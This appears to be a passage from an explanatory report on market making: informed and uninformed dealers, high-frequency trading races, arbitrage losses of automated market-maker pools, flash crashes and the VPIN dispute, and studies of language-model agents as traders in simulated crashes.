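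Oberle and colleagues also compared simpler rules with the trained makers to see which response helped more. With a perfectly informed rival, an uninformed maker that always posted the same symmetric quote scored 24.2 less than the trained one. Widening its spread whenever its rivals' quotes leaned strongly one way reduced the shortfall only to 18.2, while leaning in the same direction reduced it to 4.5.

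The closest earlier theory predicts wider spreads. In a 2006 model by Calcagno and Lovo, one dealer knows an asset's value and the others don't. An uninformed dealer who offers a better price than the informed one has probably made a mistake, so the uninformed dealers quote cautiously. The spread is positive even though no customer knows the asset's value. In their numerical example, it widens as the announcement of that value approaches.

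Several differences could account for the disagreement. Calcagno and Lovo give every trade to the dealer with the best price, whereas Oberle and colleagues assign orders at random, with better prices more likely to win. When Oberle and colleagues changed this rule so that the best price always traded first, the uninformed makers still didn't widen their spreads. The background quote was also absorbing most of the toxic orders that the informed maker avoided. When they made it widen after losses, the uninformed makers received more toxic orders as their rival's signal improved, but their spreads stayed flat. Oberle and colleagues think this is because the informed maker also quotes more tightly, so a rival that widened would lose too many orders.

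The most important remaining difference seems to be the kind of private information. The dealer in Calcagno and Lovo's model knows the asset's final value, while the informed market maker in the simulation knows something that will be out of date in about five steps. A market maker that had heard where Jeff Bezos planned to spend Sunday would be closer to Calcagno and Lovo's case, and its rivals might have good reason to widen their spreads. A software upgrade is more likely to provide a better short-term model of order flow, which fits the simulation.

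The trained makers had also not reached an equilibrium, since an uninformed maker could have scored higher. Oberle and colleagues replaced one with a program first trained without seeing its rivals' quotes. After some further training, the program scored 12 to 25 more per episode than the maker it replaced, mostly by holding smaller positions. Its spread didn't respond to the rival's information either.

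### Why makers earned more when more traders were informed

In the simulation mentioned earlier, makers' profits rose with the share of informed traders. This seems to contradict break-even theory, which predicts zero profit at any share. The simulation, from *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026), had four makers trained with reinforcement learning, two of which saw a noisy estimate of the asset's true value. Orders arrived in bursts, and the price moved only through quotes and trades in the order book.

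In a calm market with 1% of traders informed, the four market makers together lost 1.18 per episode. They made 4.49 with 5% informed, 9.92 with 10%, and between 11 and 15 at every share from 30% upwards. Most of the improvement came as the informed share rose from 1% to 10%. In a more volatile market, they made 11.47 with 95% informed, 2.69 with 99% and 12.82 with 100%, so the upward trend is weak.

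The informed traders in this simulation also cost the market maker less than Glosten and Milgrom's do. When the price equals the share's true value, they buy and sell at the same rate as everyone else and pay the spread on each trade. They favour buying or selling only when the price differs from the true value, and they trade more as the gap widens. If the maker bids $98 and asks $102 for a share worth $101, an informed trader cannot profit from either quote. Glosten and Milgrom's informed trader would not trade, but the simulation's may still buy at $102, earning the maker $1.

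When 95% of traders were informed, the price in the calm market usually stayed within one or two ticks of the true value. The makers' spreads averaged between 2.4 and 2.8 ticks, so they lost little or nothing on many informed orders. When 1% were informed, the price moved much further from the true value, and the makers lost money when it reversed.

Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin contrast this with a model by Barucci, Mathieu and Sánchez-Betancourt, in which the makers quote around a price that comes from outside. Informed trading cannot bring that price closer to the true value, so it only hurts the makers, who do worse as the informed share rises. In break-even theory, informed trading does correct the price, but the makers gain nothing from the correction because competition removes their profits. Four learning makers that dislike large positions and collect a rebate from the exchange on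 every trade can keep some of the benefit of the correction.

The market makers' spreads hardly changed with the share of informed traders, which explained less than 5% of the variation in the average spread for every type of maker. An observer could not have told from the quotes alone whether 5% or 95% of traders were informed.

### What a spread reveals

In Colliard and colleagues' baseline market, an ask of 5 is 3 above the average share value of 2. The shares that clients buy at that price are worth 2.90 on average, so adverse selection accounts for 0.90 of this half-spread and the other 2.10 is markup. An outsider who saw only the quotes and assumed that the makers were breaking even would attribute the whole half-spread to informed clients. The markup can be measured after trades as the realised spread.

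If learning programs widen their quotes, the risk from informed trading has probably risen, but if they leave their quotes alone, that risk may have stayed the same or fallen sharply. A trader who compares this week's spread with last week's would therefore notice an increase in informed trading much sooner than a decrease.

The spread is even less useful for detecting gaps between the makers. Oberle and colleagues suggest that regulators look at how profits are divided among makers, since the informed maker's score doubled while its rivals' spreads stayed the same. Exchanges can see how profits are divided, but a customer's agent usually can't.

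The customer's agent sees the quotes, and the informed maker's quotes are the most likely to attract it. When that maker expects the price to rise, it raises its bid. An agent that sells to the highest bidder therefore tends to sell to the best-informed maker just before the price goes up. The loss on each trade is small, and the agent's record will show that it got the best available price.

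## Speed as an information advantage

The informed market maker in that simulation had a signal that its rivals lacked. A trader can gain the same kind of advantage from public news by acting on it before quotes change, as the agent watching the regulator's website did.

### A quote as a free option

A posted quote works like an option because it gives other traders the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a fixed price. Adadurov and colleagues credit the economists Copeland and Galai with turning this idea into a pricing problem in 1983. Nobody pays for the option in advance, so the market maker has to recover its cost through the spread.

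An option is worth more when prices move a lot and when it lasts longer. If a price moves in small random steps, it typically moves about 3.5 times as far while a quote stands for twelve seconds as it would in one. The real difference can be larger. Adadurov and colleagues tracked ether on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, from June to August 2026. The price moved by an average of 0.29 basis points over one second and 1.88 over twelve, more than six times as far. It didn't move at all in 73% of seconds, and in the others it tended to jump.

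### A spread with no private information

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the cost of speed to exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if every firm sees the same news at the same instant and owns the same equipment, one firm's order arrives first.

In their model, investors arrive at random and pay the half-spread to trade one share. Now and then, public news makes the share's value jump. The market maker then tries to cancel its quote while other fast firms try to trade against it. The half-spread that balances the two flows satisfies

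investors per minute × half-spread = jumps per minute × (jump size − half-spread)

Suppose ten investors arrive each minute and the asset's value jumps by 10 cents once a minute. If h is the half-spread in cents, then 10h = 10 − h, so h = 10/11, or about 0.91 cents. Investors pay 9.1 cents a minute in total, and one successful trade against an outdated quote earns the same amount.

Suppose five equally fast firms compete. One posts the quote, and the other four wait to trade against it when the price jumps. The market maker cancels in time after one jump in five, so it loses an average of 7.3 cents a minute to the other firms and keeps 1.8 of the 9.1 cents it collects from investors. Each of the other firms wins one race in five and also makes 1.8 cents a minute. No firm gains by changing roles. Together they collect 9.1 cents a minute from investors, although none knows anything the others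 don't.

Reaction time doesn't appear in the formula, so if all five firms cut theirs from a millisecond to a microsecond, one of them would still come first and investors would pay as much as before. But a firm that stayed at a millisecond would lose its 1.8 cents, so each firm will spend up to that amount to keep pace.

With five investors a minute instead of ten, the half-spread rises to 1.67 cents because fewer investors share the cost of each jump.

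### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data don't show these races, because an order that arrives too late never appears in the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses a record of every message between the London Stock Exchange and its members, including replies telling a firm that its order or cancellation had failed. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the record, which contains about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015 and covers the 350 largest listed companies.

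The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book, within half a millisecond. At least one had to be trying to trade, and at least one had to succeed while another failed.

The 100 largest stocks each averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, Aquilina and colleagues would have expected fewer than four such close arrivals a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

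In one of these large stocks, races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. The average race was worth slightly more than half a tick, or about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner was losing money a second later.

These small sums add up to 0.42 basis points of everything traded, or 0.53 if only trades outside races bear the cost. The average effective spread was a little over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. That would save about 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. They put the annual total at £60 million in the UK and about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

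Six firms won 82% of the races and took about 80% of the shares traded in them, but they had posted only 42% of the quotes that racers hit. Slower participants had posted the rest. In the five-firm example, a slow market maker would lose every race and pay out the full 9.1 cents a minute that it collects, breaking even while the fast firms made a profit. Aquilina and colleagues prove that slow firms can stay in the market on these terms.

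### Pools that cannot cancel

Some market makers never cancel their quotes. One kind, the automated market maker, is a program on a blockchain that holds a pool of two assets and trades them at a price set by a formula. The people who supply the assets, called liquidity providers, receive the trading fees. The simplest common formula, used by constant-product pools, keeps the product of the two holdings fixed.

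Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and $200,000, so its price is $2,000 per ether and the pool is worth $400,000. The price on a large exchange then rises 5% to $2,100. An arbitrageur buys ether from the pool until its price matches. The product of the two balances has to stay at 20 million, so the pool ends with 97.59 ether and $204,939. The arbitrageur pays $4,939 for 2.41 ether, or about $2,049 each, and can sell them on the exchange for $5,061. The $122 profit is the liquidity providers' loss. A 5% fall would cost them $128.

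Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, compare the pool with an investor who makes the same trades at the outside price. The pool falls behind by half the price change on every unit it trades, because its own price moves gradually from the old value to the new one. The number of units traded also grows with the price change, so the loss grows with its square. For a constant-product pool, the result is

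loss per day = (daily variance / 8) × value of the pool

At 5% daily volatility, variance is 0.05², or 0.0025, and an eighth of that is about 3 basis points. This matches the example, where the average loss of $125 is 3.1 basis points of $400,000. Over a year, losses at this rate would total about 11% of the pool. Splitting the day into a hundred small random moves gives the same daily total, since each move causes a hundredth of the loss.

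The factor of 1/8 comes from holding equal values of the two assets. *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which a pool that keeps a share w of its value in one asset loses variance × w(1 − w) / 2. An 80/20 pool therefore loses 36% less than a 50/50 pool, partly because it trades less when the price moves.

Liquidity providers often measure their loss by comparing the pool with simply holding the original assets. By that measure, the loss disappears if ether returns to $2,000, so many people call it "impermanent". But an investor who copied the pool's trades at market prices would have sold 2.41 ether at $2,100 and bought them back at $2,000, making $241 that the pool did not.

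Fees reduce the loss because an arbitrageur waits until the price gap exceeds the fee. In *Loss-Versus-Rebalancing under Deterministic and Generalized block-times*, Nezlobin and Tassy (2025) derive a formula for the loss that remains when a blockchain processes trades in batches, called blocks, at fixed intervals. The table applies it to ether's volatility last summer, measured at 47.8% a year.

| Pool's fee (basis points) | Loss remaining with 12-second blocks | Loss remaining with 1-second blocks |
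|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 26% | 9% |
| 30 | 5% | 2% |

At a volatility of about 2.5% a day, a constant-product pool worth $10 million would lose roughly $780 a day without fees and about $42 with a 0.3% fee. These figures are probably too low, especially for one-second blocks, because the formula assumes that prices move randomly without jumps, and ether's price does jump.

Trading records show arbitrageurs taking advantage of outdated prices. Adadurov and colleagues examined 1.7 million trades in four Ethereum pools from June to August 2026. When ether had been moving quickly, traders who bought into a rise or sold into a fall got a price about 0.9 basis points better than the midpoint price on Binance, even after paying the pool's fee. Traders who went against the move got a price 3.5 basis points worse than the Binance price. The price in the busiest pool reflected 60% of a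 Binance price move within the same twelve seconds and 96% within a minute.

A liquidity provider would have trouble noticing arbitrage losses in its own results. In one large pool, Milionis and colleagues found that the price of ether explained 99.991% of the variation in profits, while fees and arbitrage losses explained the remaining 0.009%. An owner who judged an AI agent by its raw profit from supplying such a pool would mostly be measuring changes in the price of ether.

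### Slow, capable models and quick, weak ones

The trading races that researchers have measured mostly involve machines reacting to other prices, which takes almost no reasoning. A language model can't compete in a race that lasts ten microseconds, and the six models that traded on Kalshi made a decision only every 15 to 45 minutes. But some news takes longer to understand than to receive. There is little direct evidence on whether fast, less capable agents or slower, more capable ones profit from such news, so the answer has to come from theory.

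Suppose a court publishes a long ruling that decides how a contract will settle, while the contract is quoted at 48 cents bid and 52 cents ask. A quick agent reads the ruling in five seconds and gets the outcome right 70% of the time. A slow agent takes a minute and is right 95% of the time. The quick agent trades first and expects to make 18 cents a contract.

If the quick agent bought, a market maker that knows how reliable such buyers are would move its quotes to about 68 and 72 cents. The slow agent would still make an average of 36 cents, compared with 43 if it had traded first. About half of that profit comes from the 32% of cases in which it disagrees with the quick agent. In those cases, the price has usually moved the wrong way.

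The slow agent's advantage depends on the ruling being hard to read. If the quick agent were right 99% of the time, its purchase would move the price to about 99 cents, and even a slow agent that never made a mistake would earn only about 1 cent on average. The example also assumes that the two agents make independent mistakes. The language models that Spiro tested on forecasting questions made strongly correlated mistakes, and correlation like that would leave the slow agent with fewer errors to correct.

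A slow agent is in a worse position when it posts quotes, because its earlier quote remains open to faster traders while it thinks. Adadurov and colleagues calculated that a market maker that updates its price every twelve seconds would need to refuse at least 84.5% of informed orders to match the spread of one that updates every second and refuses nothing. That estimate comes from ether prices, where the news is a number on another exchange. The required refusal rate would probably be lower for news that takes a minute to interpret, because fast traders would need that minute too. But a market maker can't refuse orders at all on an open order book.

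An owner can combine a slow model with a fast program. Before a scheduled announcement, the model can work out what price each possible result would justify, so that the program can trade or cancel quotes within milliseconds of the news. This works for a drug approval or an earnings report, whose possible outcomes are known in advance, but not for a surprise. When unexpected news appears, the program can cancel every quote and leave the model to decide when to return. This protects one market maker at low cost, but if many used the same trigger, they would all withdraw at once.

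### Slowing the race

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them at the single price where supply meets demand.

In the earlier example of a 10-cent jump, the first firm to arrive under continuous trading buys at 0.91 cents above the old value. In an auction, all four rivals can bid for the same share before it sells. Each gains by outbidding the others until the price is close to the new value, so the market maker sells at a fair price even if it failed to cancel its old quote.

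The market maker will also usually have time to cancel its quotes. If the fastest firm reacts one millisecond sooner, that lead matters only when news arrives in one particular millisecond of each hundred, or 1% of the time.

The average investor would wait a twentieth of a second longer to trade, which hardly matters to a person. Researchers disagree about how long the interval should be. Adadurov and colleagues cite a calculation by Fricke and Gerig that a few seconds would be best for a typical large US stock. The larger obstacle is probably that exchanges make money by selling fast connections and data. Adadurov and colleagues cite this as Budish's explanation for why established exchanges haven't adopted the idea.

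A smaller change is a short delay, or speed bump, which holds orders that would trade against a quote but lets market makers cancel immediately. Aquilina and colleagues list five such proposals from exchanges between 2015 and 2019. A delay helps only market makers who can cancel before it ends, and many may be too slow. Within half a millisecond, the average London race contained about three attempts to trade but only 0.4 attempts to cancel, although some market makers may not have tried because they already knew their quote had traded.

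The delay also gives the market maker a free option of its own, because it can watch other prices while an investor's order waits and withdraw its quote if the trade has become a bad one. The longer the delay, the less the investor can rely on the quote. A delay on one exchange can also concentrate informed trading on an exchange without one, as happens in a model by Brolley and Cimon that Adadurov and colleagues describe.

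An exchange could protect quotes more directly by cancelling or moving them itself whenever a reference price changes. The market maker wouldn't need to be fast, but everyone would depend on the exchange's choice of reference. One false reading could remove every protected quote at once.

Market makers can also protect themselves by quoting further from the current price. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, examined 738,393 trades in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Regular market makers made 91.4% of their profit when contracts settled, rather than from buying and selling beforehand. Zang and colleagues infer that these market makers were quoting beyond where news could move the price.

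In the model built on this evidence, informed traders give up on the order book and trade with an automated market maker, which has to accept their orders. None of the markets studied had one, so the data don't test that prediction.

Faster blocks help blockchain pools most where fees are low, as the table shows. Nezlobin and Tassy also prove that pools lose less to arbitrage when blocks are evenly spaced than when they are irregular. However, faster blocks attract more arbitrage trades, each of them smaller. Adadurov and colleagues cite their own earlier simulations, in which one-second intervals raised the number of arbitrage trades between pools and exchanges by 535%. Other designers accept the arbitrage and auction the right to carry it out, which returns some of the profit to liquidity providers.

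None of these remedies was designed for agents that need different amounts of time to think. The quick and slow agents reading the court ruling finish 55 seconds apart. For that gap to matter in only 1% of cases, as the one-millisecond gap did, auctions would have to run every 5,500 seconds, or about every hour and a half. Investors would wait an average of 46 minutes to trade, and the agent that read the ruling better would still profit from the auction.

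## Sudden withdrawal of liquidity in automated markets

If most market makers cancel their quotes within the same few seconds, the market loses nearly all its depth, the quantity on offer near the current price. Such a withdrawal takes seconds or minutes and often reverses within hours. A market can close more slowly as uninformed traders leave, but a sudden withdrawal can happen without any informed trader, because market makers have other reasons to leave.

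### Four reasons to stop quoting

A market maker that fears informed orders widens its quotes. In the share example, raising the assumed fraction of informed orders from 0.2 to 0.6 moves the quotes from $98 and $102 to $94 and $106. If the fear is justified, the price stays at its new level, because the informed traders had good reason to sell.

A market maker that reaches its inventory limit withdraws from only one side of the market. If it will hold at most 500 shares and has just bought 500, it removes its bid but keeps its ask, since it now wants to sell. With fewer bids in the market, the price falls until someone else finds the shares cheap enough to buy. If the original seller had no private information, the price then returns to roughly where it started.

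A market maker can also withdraw from one market because of losses in another. If it loses heavily on oil, its lender may demand more collateral, and it may have to sell shares and stop quoting them even though nothing has happened to the companies that issued them. An exchange can force the same kind of sale on any trader who has borrowed to trade.

Market makers may follow similar risk rules. Suppose ten firms each limit a typical day's loss to $1 million. If an asset usually moves 2% a day, each firm can hold $50 million of it. If its volatility triples to 6%, each has to cut its position to about $17 million. All ten measure the same prices, so they cut at about the same time, regardless of who is trading or why. Such simultaneous cuts are more likely if AI agents run on the same model or copy the same published design.

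| Reason for leaving | Spread | Depth | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of informed orders | Widens in both directions | Falls on both sides | Quotes return once the news is public, but the price stays where it went |
| Inventory limits | Widens as bids drop away | Falls mainly on the side under pressure | The price returns when other buyers arrive |
| Losses or forced sales elsewhere | Widens in several markets | Falls on both sides, even where nothing has happened | Slow, because firms need new capital |
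| Shared risk rules | Jumps at many firms together | Falls on both sides at once | Quick if volatility drops or a timer runs out |

A price that bounces back is good evidence that the sellers weren't informed, but weaker evidence about why the market makers left, because they had to decide whether to leave before the price recovered.

### 6 May 2010

The best-documented sudden withdrawal happened in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

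That rule let the program sell faster as trading volume rose. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports average trading of about 99 contracts a second over the previous three days. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed well over two hours to finish. Instead it sold about 35,000 in thirteen and a half minutes, or 2,600 a minute, which implies that the whole market was trading about 29,000 a minute. Much of that volume came from traders passing contracts to each other, which made the program sell faster but added no lasting demand.

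By 2:45 p.m., bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the crash. The disruption was worse in individual stocks and funds, where more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

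Kirilenko and colleagues had the records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They picked out accounts that traded often but ended each day with almost no position. They labeled the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, nearly 200, "Market Makers". The 16 accounts did about a third of all trading on the earlier days.

The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the two groups combined never held more than 6,000. While the price fell, large investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other large investors bought, so the two groups could have absorbed less than a fifth of the difference. Most of it went to traders who probably bought futures while selling the underlying shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

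The researchers related second-by-second changes in each group's holdings to changes in price to see whether the groups behaved differently in the crash. For the High Frequency Traders, the relationship during the fall was statistically indistinguishable from the one on the previous three days, but for the Market Makers it changed. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. This fits the inventory explanation well, since firms that always resell what they buy within minutes will do the same in a crash, when buyers are scarce.

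The finding has two important limits. First, the records cover only completed trades, so a firm that cancelled its quotes would not appear to have changed its behaviour. Second, the High Frequency Traders already habitually traded against outdated quotes, unlike a patient market maker. On the earlier days, they made 34% of takers' purchases at the ask, but 58% of the last hundred contracts bought before the ask rose.

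Adverse selection explains little of the size of this crash. The large seller was hedging, the price recovered in little more than half an hour, and the shortage of inventory capacity was easily large enough to account for the fall. Adverse selection may still explain part of the change in the Market Makers' behaviour, because nobody told them that the seller was hedging.

### Smaller crashes in French stocks

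High-frequency traders look worse in a study of smaller crashes. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found 148 sudden price falls in 37 large French stocks during 2013. In one, shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes and then partly recovered. The French regulator had labelled each trader as a specialist high-frequency firm, an investment bank with high-frequency trading, or a slower trader, so the researchers could see which types were buying and selling.

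High-frequency traders took liquidity in these crashes, and slower traders supplied it by buying at the reduced prices. Most of the crashes began with selling by investment banks and their clients, and Bellia and colleagues judge that this selling was informed. The banks' own market makers then started selling. The specialist firms worsened the crashes mainly through their quotes. Some had agreed with the exchange to keep quoting in return for rebates and lower fees, but these rewards weren't enough to keep them buying.

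The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. Kirilenko and colleagues selected accounts that kept their holdings near zero, which would have excluded many of the French investment banks because they often didn't. A trader can also deepen a crash without changing its behavior if it usually sells just before prices fall. The French study covers many crashes in which someone may well have had private information about one company, while the American study covers a single afternoon of trading in a contract on 500 companies.

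Bellia and colleagues attribute the market makers' selling to fear of informed traders. A firm that had reached its inventory limit would also sell, so the selling alone doesn't show that fear was the cause. But Bellia and colleagues' evidence that the first sellers were informed makes fear a more plausible explanation here than in 2010. The price also recovered only partly in the Technip example, as expected if some of the selling reflected real news.

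Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues reportedly found that high-frequency traders supplied liquidity when one stock moved sharply, but took it when several moved at once. The difference seems to reflect limited capacity, since a firm can absorb selling in one stock far more easily than in twenty.

### Can order flow give a warning?

If fear of informed traders drives some withdrawals, a measure of how likely informed trading is might help predict them. The best-known candidate is VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, which Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara developed after the 2010 crash. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* presents it as a measure of how toxic order flow is, updated as trading goes on.

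To calculate VPIN, divide trading into buckets that each contain the same number of contracts, V. In each bucket, count the contracts that takers bought, B, and the contracts that takers sold, S. Then average the imbalance over the last n buckets, commonly 50:

VPIN = (1/n) × the sum over n buckets of |B − S| / V

In the share example, good news produces 60 purchases and 40 sales in every 100 trades. The imbalance is 0.2, which equals the informed share. But the imbalance would also be 0.2 if the 20 extra buyers were copies of one uninformed model.

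Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN for the E-mini reached the highest level in the contract's history by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, two minutes before the sell program began. O'Hara said at the time that "our measure hit historic levels" an hour or more before the crash. If that were true, exchanges could have used VPIN as a warning.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rebuilt the measure and got a different result. VPIN was high just before the crash, at about 0.53, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days since January 2008, more than 4% of the days in that period. It reached its record high only after the crash. A newer version of the measure had been higher on 49 earlier days.

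Easley and colleagues replied in a paper with the same main title, *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2012), accusing the critics of attacking a method its inventors do not advocate and conclusions they never drew. Easley and colleagues later argued that VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) calculate that an hour before the crash VPIN was at the 95% level on the original version and only 79% on the newer one. A 99% reading is also less rare than it sounds, because VPIN updates about 50 times a day. The newer version reaches that level on about eight days a year.

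The more important argument is about how to tell purchases from sales. The data recorded the price and size of each trade but not whether the buyer or the seller initiated it. Easley and colleagues grouped trades into one-minute bars and originally counted every trade in a bar as buying if the price had risen and selling if it had fallen.

VPIN rises when trading gets busier, even if takers are evenly balanced, because the measure counts each one-minute bar as all buying or all selling. For the E-mini, a bucket held 40,000 contracts, or about seven bars on a normal day. If each bar's label were a coin toss, the average imbalance would be 0.31. When the market trades 40,000 contracts a minute, a bucket is a single bar and the imbalance is 1, whatever the actual mix of buying and selling.

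The newer version of VPIN splits each bar between purchases and sales according to how far the price moved. Easley and colleagues defend this because labelling individual trades in a fast market produces many errors. Andersen and Bondarenko answer that the measure then rises whenever prices move a lot, and large price moves tend to follow large price moves anyway. *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2015) used accurate labels based on quotes to show that VPIN predicted volatility only because of its labelling errors. Researchers at a US national laboratory confirmed that high VPIN readings come before volatile periods, but critics say they didn't compare VPIN with simpler predictors.

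The critics have the stronger case on early warning. Half an hour before the crash, one of their simpler predictors, an index of expected volatility divided by its average over the past month, was near its 99% level, while the newer VPIN was at about 80%.

One-sided trading can still be a useful warning, as it was for makers in Kalshi's single-name markets. But it didn't help makers in Kalshi's broad-based markets, and a contract on the S&P 500 is also very broad-based.

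### 10 October 2025

The largest forced sell-off in cryptocurrency history took place mostly in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a price with borrowed money. A trader with $10,000 of collateral might hold a $100,000 position in bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange liquidates the position before that happens, forcibly selling it at whatever price it can get.

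Ved's *The Great De-Leveraging* recounts that on Friday 10 October, President Trump threatened at about 15:00 UTC to retaliate against Chinese export restrictions, and that at 20:50 the US government announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within hours, according to figures in Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

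The exchange Hyperliquid runs on a public blockchain, so researchers can see who was quoting. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (Sepper, 2026) calculated the effective number of liquidity providers for each of 184 tokens. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the providers' shares of the quotes. Four providers with equal shares give 4, but if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the effective number is 1.9.

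| Time (UTC) | Effective providers per token | Largest provider's share |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 8.7 | 24% |
| 20:00 | 5.2 | 38% |
| 21:00 | 2.8 | 51% |
| 22:00 | 4.1 | 42% |
| Midnight | 6.9 | 31% |

At 21:00, 134 of the 184 tokens had fewer than three effective providers. This measure doesn't account for the amounts offered, so it would stay the same if every provider cut the size of its quotes by 90%. According to Sepper's depth figures, the total on offer within 1% of the current price fell from $1.12 billion on the morning of 9 October to $742 million the next morning, and then to $284 million at 20:00.

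Informed selling is one possible cause, but there is no direct evidence of it. Garcia Seuma found that the ratio of takers' purchases to their sales became unusually steady before six large crypto crashes, including this one, and interpreted this as persistently one-sided trading. The ratio could also be steady because purchases and sales were balanced. Even if the trading was one-sided, the sellers may have been following the trend or reacting to public news. Before two of the six crashes, the ratio's steadiness was within the range of ordinary days.

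But public news can also cause adverse selection, and after the tariff threat the next headline could have left every quote out of date. The timing fits this explanation. A third of Hyperliquid's depth had gone by Friday morning, and three quarters by 50 minutes before the tariff announcement. But Sepper dates the start of the forced sell-off to 20:00, while in other records nearly all of it came after 20:50, so the exact order of events is uncertain.

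Forced liquidations set off less further selling than people often suppose. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, estimated from Hyperliquid's trade records that each dollar of forced selling caused at most $0.20 of further forced selling. At that rate, $100 of forced sales sets off another $20, which sets off $4, and so on, for a total of $125. For the chain to sustain itself, each dollar would have to cause at least another dollar of forced selling.

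The same estimates suggest that forced sales on this exchange account for roughly a fifth of the price's downward moves in the half-hour from 20:50. In that time, $644 million of forced sales reached the order book, about 88% of the total after the announcement. At the price impact Garcia Seuma measured, they would have moved the price by about 2%, while the downward moves added up to about 11%.

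Forced selling could have been much more damaging without the exchange's backstop, a pool of money used to take over failing positions. The backstop absorbed 63% of forced sales, keeping them off the order book. In the worst minute it absorbed $576 million, and only $64 million reached the book.

The estimate has a large gap because it covers only Hyperliquid. A forced sale on Binance also lowers the price on Hyperliquid, since traders keep the two prices in line, and that drop appears in these figures as an outside shock. Ved counts more than $3.5 billion of liquidations in an hour across centralized exchanges, which don't publish the records needed to repeat the estimate there.

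The clearest sign of trouble unrelated to information was the price of USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar. Traders on Binance used it heavily as collateral. It fell to 67 cents there while trading at about 94 cents on Bybit, another exchange, and 99 cents on Curve. If the sellers had known something bad about USDe, its price should have fallen about as far everywhere. The token also kept its backing and soon recovered. Forced sales into an empty order book explain the price gap much better than informed selling does.

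Bitcoin's order book on Binance normally holds about $40 million on each side within 2% of the current price, but both sides thinned in the crash. Inventory limits alone would mainly have removed the bids. Either fear of the next headline or shared volatility rules could have thinned both sides, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Some market makers may also have lost their hedges. Hyperliquid covered a shortfall of $304.5 million by closing the positions of traders who were in profit. A firm that buys a token on one exchange and sells the same amount on another is hedged until an exchange closes one side of the trade. The firm is then exposed to price moves and has good reason to stop quoting.

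Adverse selection, in the form of fear of public news, seems likely to explain a substantial part of the early thinning of liquidity. It explains much less of the most extreme prices. The tariff justified some lasting fall in prices, but not a 33% discount on a dollar token or a drop of more than 70% in the token SUI within minutes.

### Simulated crashes with language-model traders

In a simulation, researchers can switch causes on and off, which they can't do with historical data. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market where a large sale hits the order book. The fall may get worse if the market maker cuts its depth as the price drops, by up to three quarters, or if a trader with borrowed money has to sell. A language model then had to choose between halving the borrower's position in advance and keeping a standing bid in the market.

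OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna picked the better remedy in 30 of 48 cases when given a description of the market and a summary of calm trading. It got 37 right when it could first test the remedies on a copy of the market, and 33 when it saw test results from an unrelated market, so part of the improvement may have come from general information about crashes. The market maker cuts its depth when the sale arrives in every version, so none completely isolates the borrower's forced sales. Still, the results suggest that observing calm trading gives limited help in predicting which problem will dominate.

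In that experiment the language model chose policy. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied language models as traders, using GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They first asked each model repeatedly whether it would buy, sell or hold a 300-share position after various price moves. Luna never traded on a price change alone. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its position was down 3%.

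Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a simulated market for a share worth $100. Each agent decided once every four minutes and sold its whole position in a single order. Other traders bought whenever the price was below $100, and price impact increased up to fivefold as the market became more volatile.

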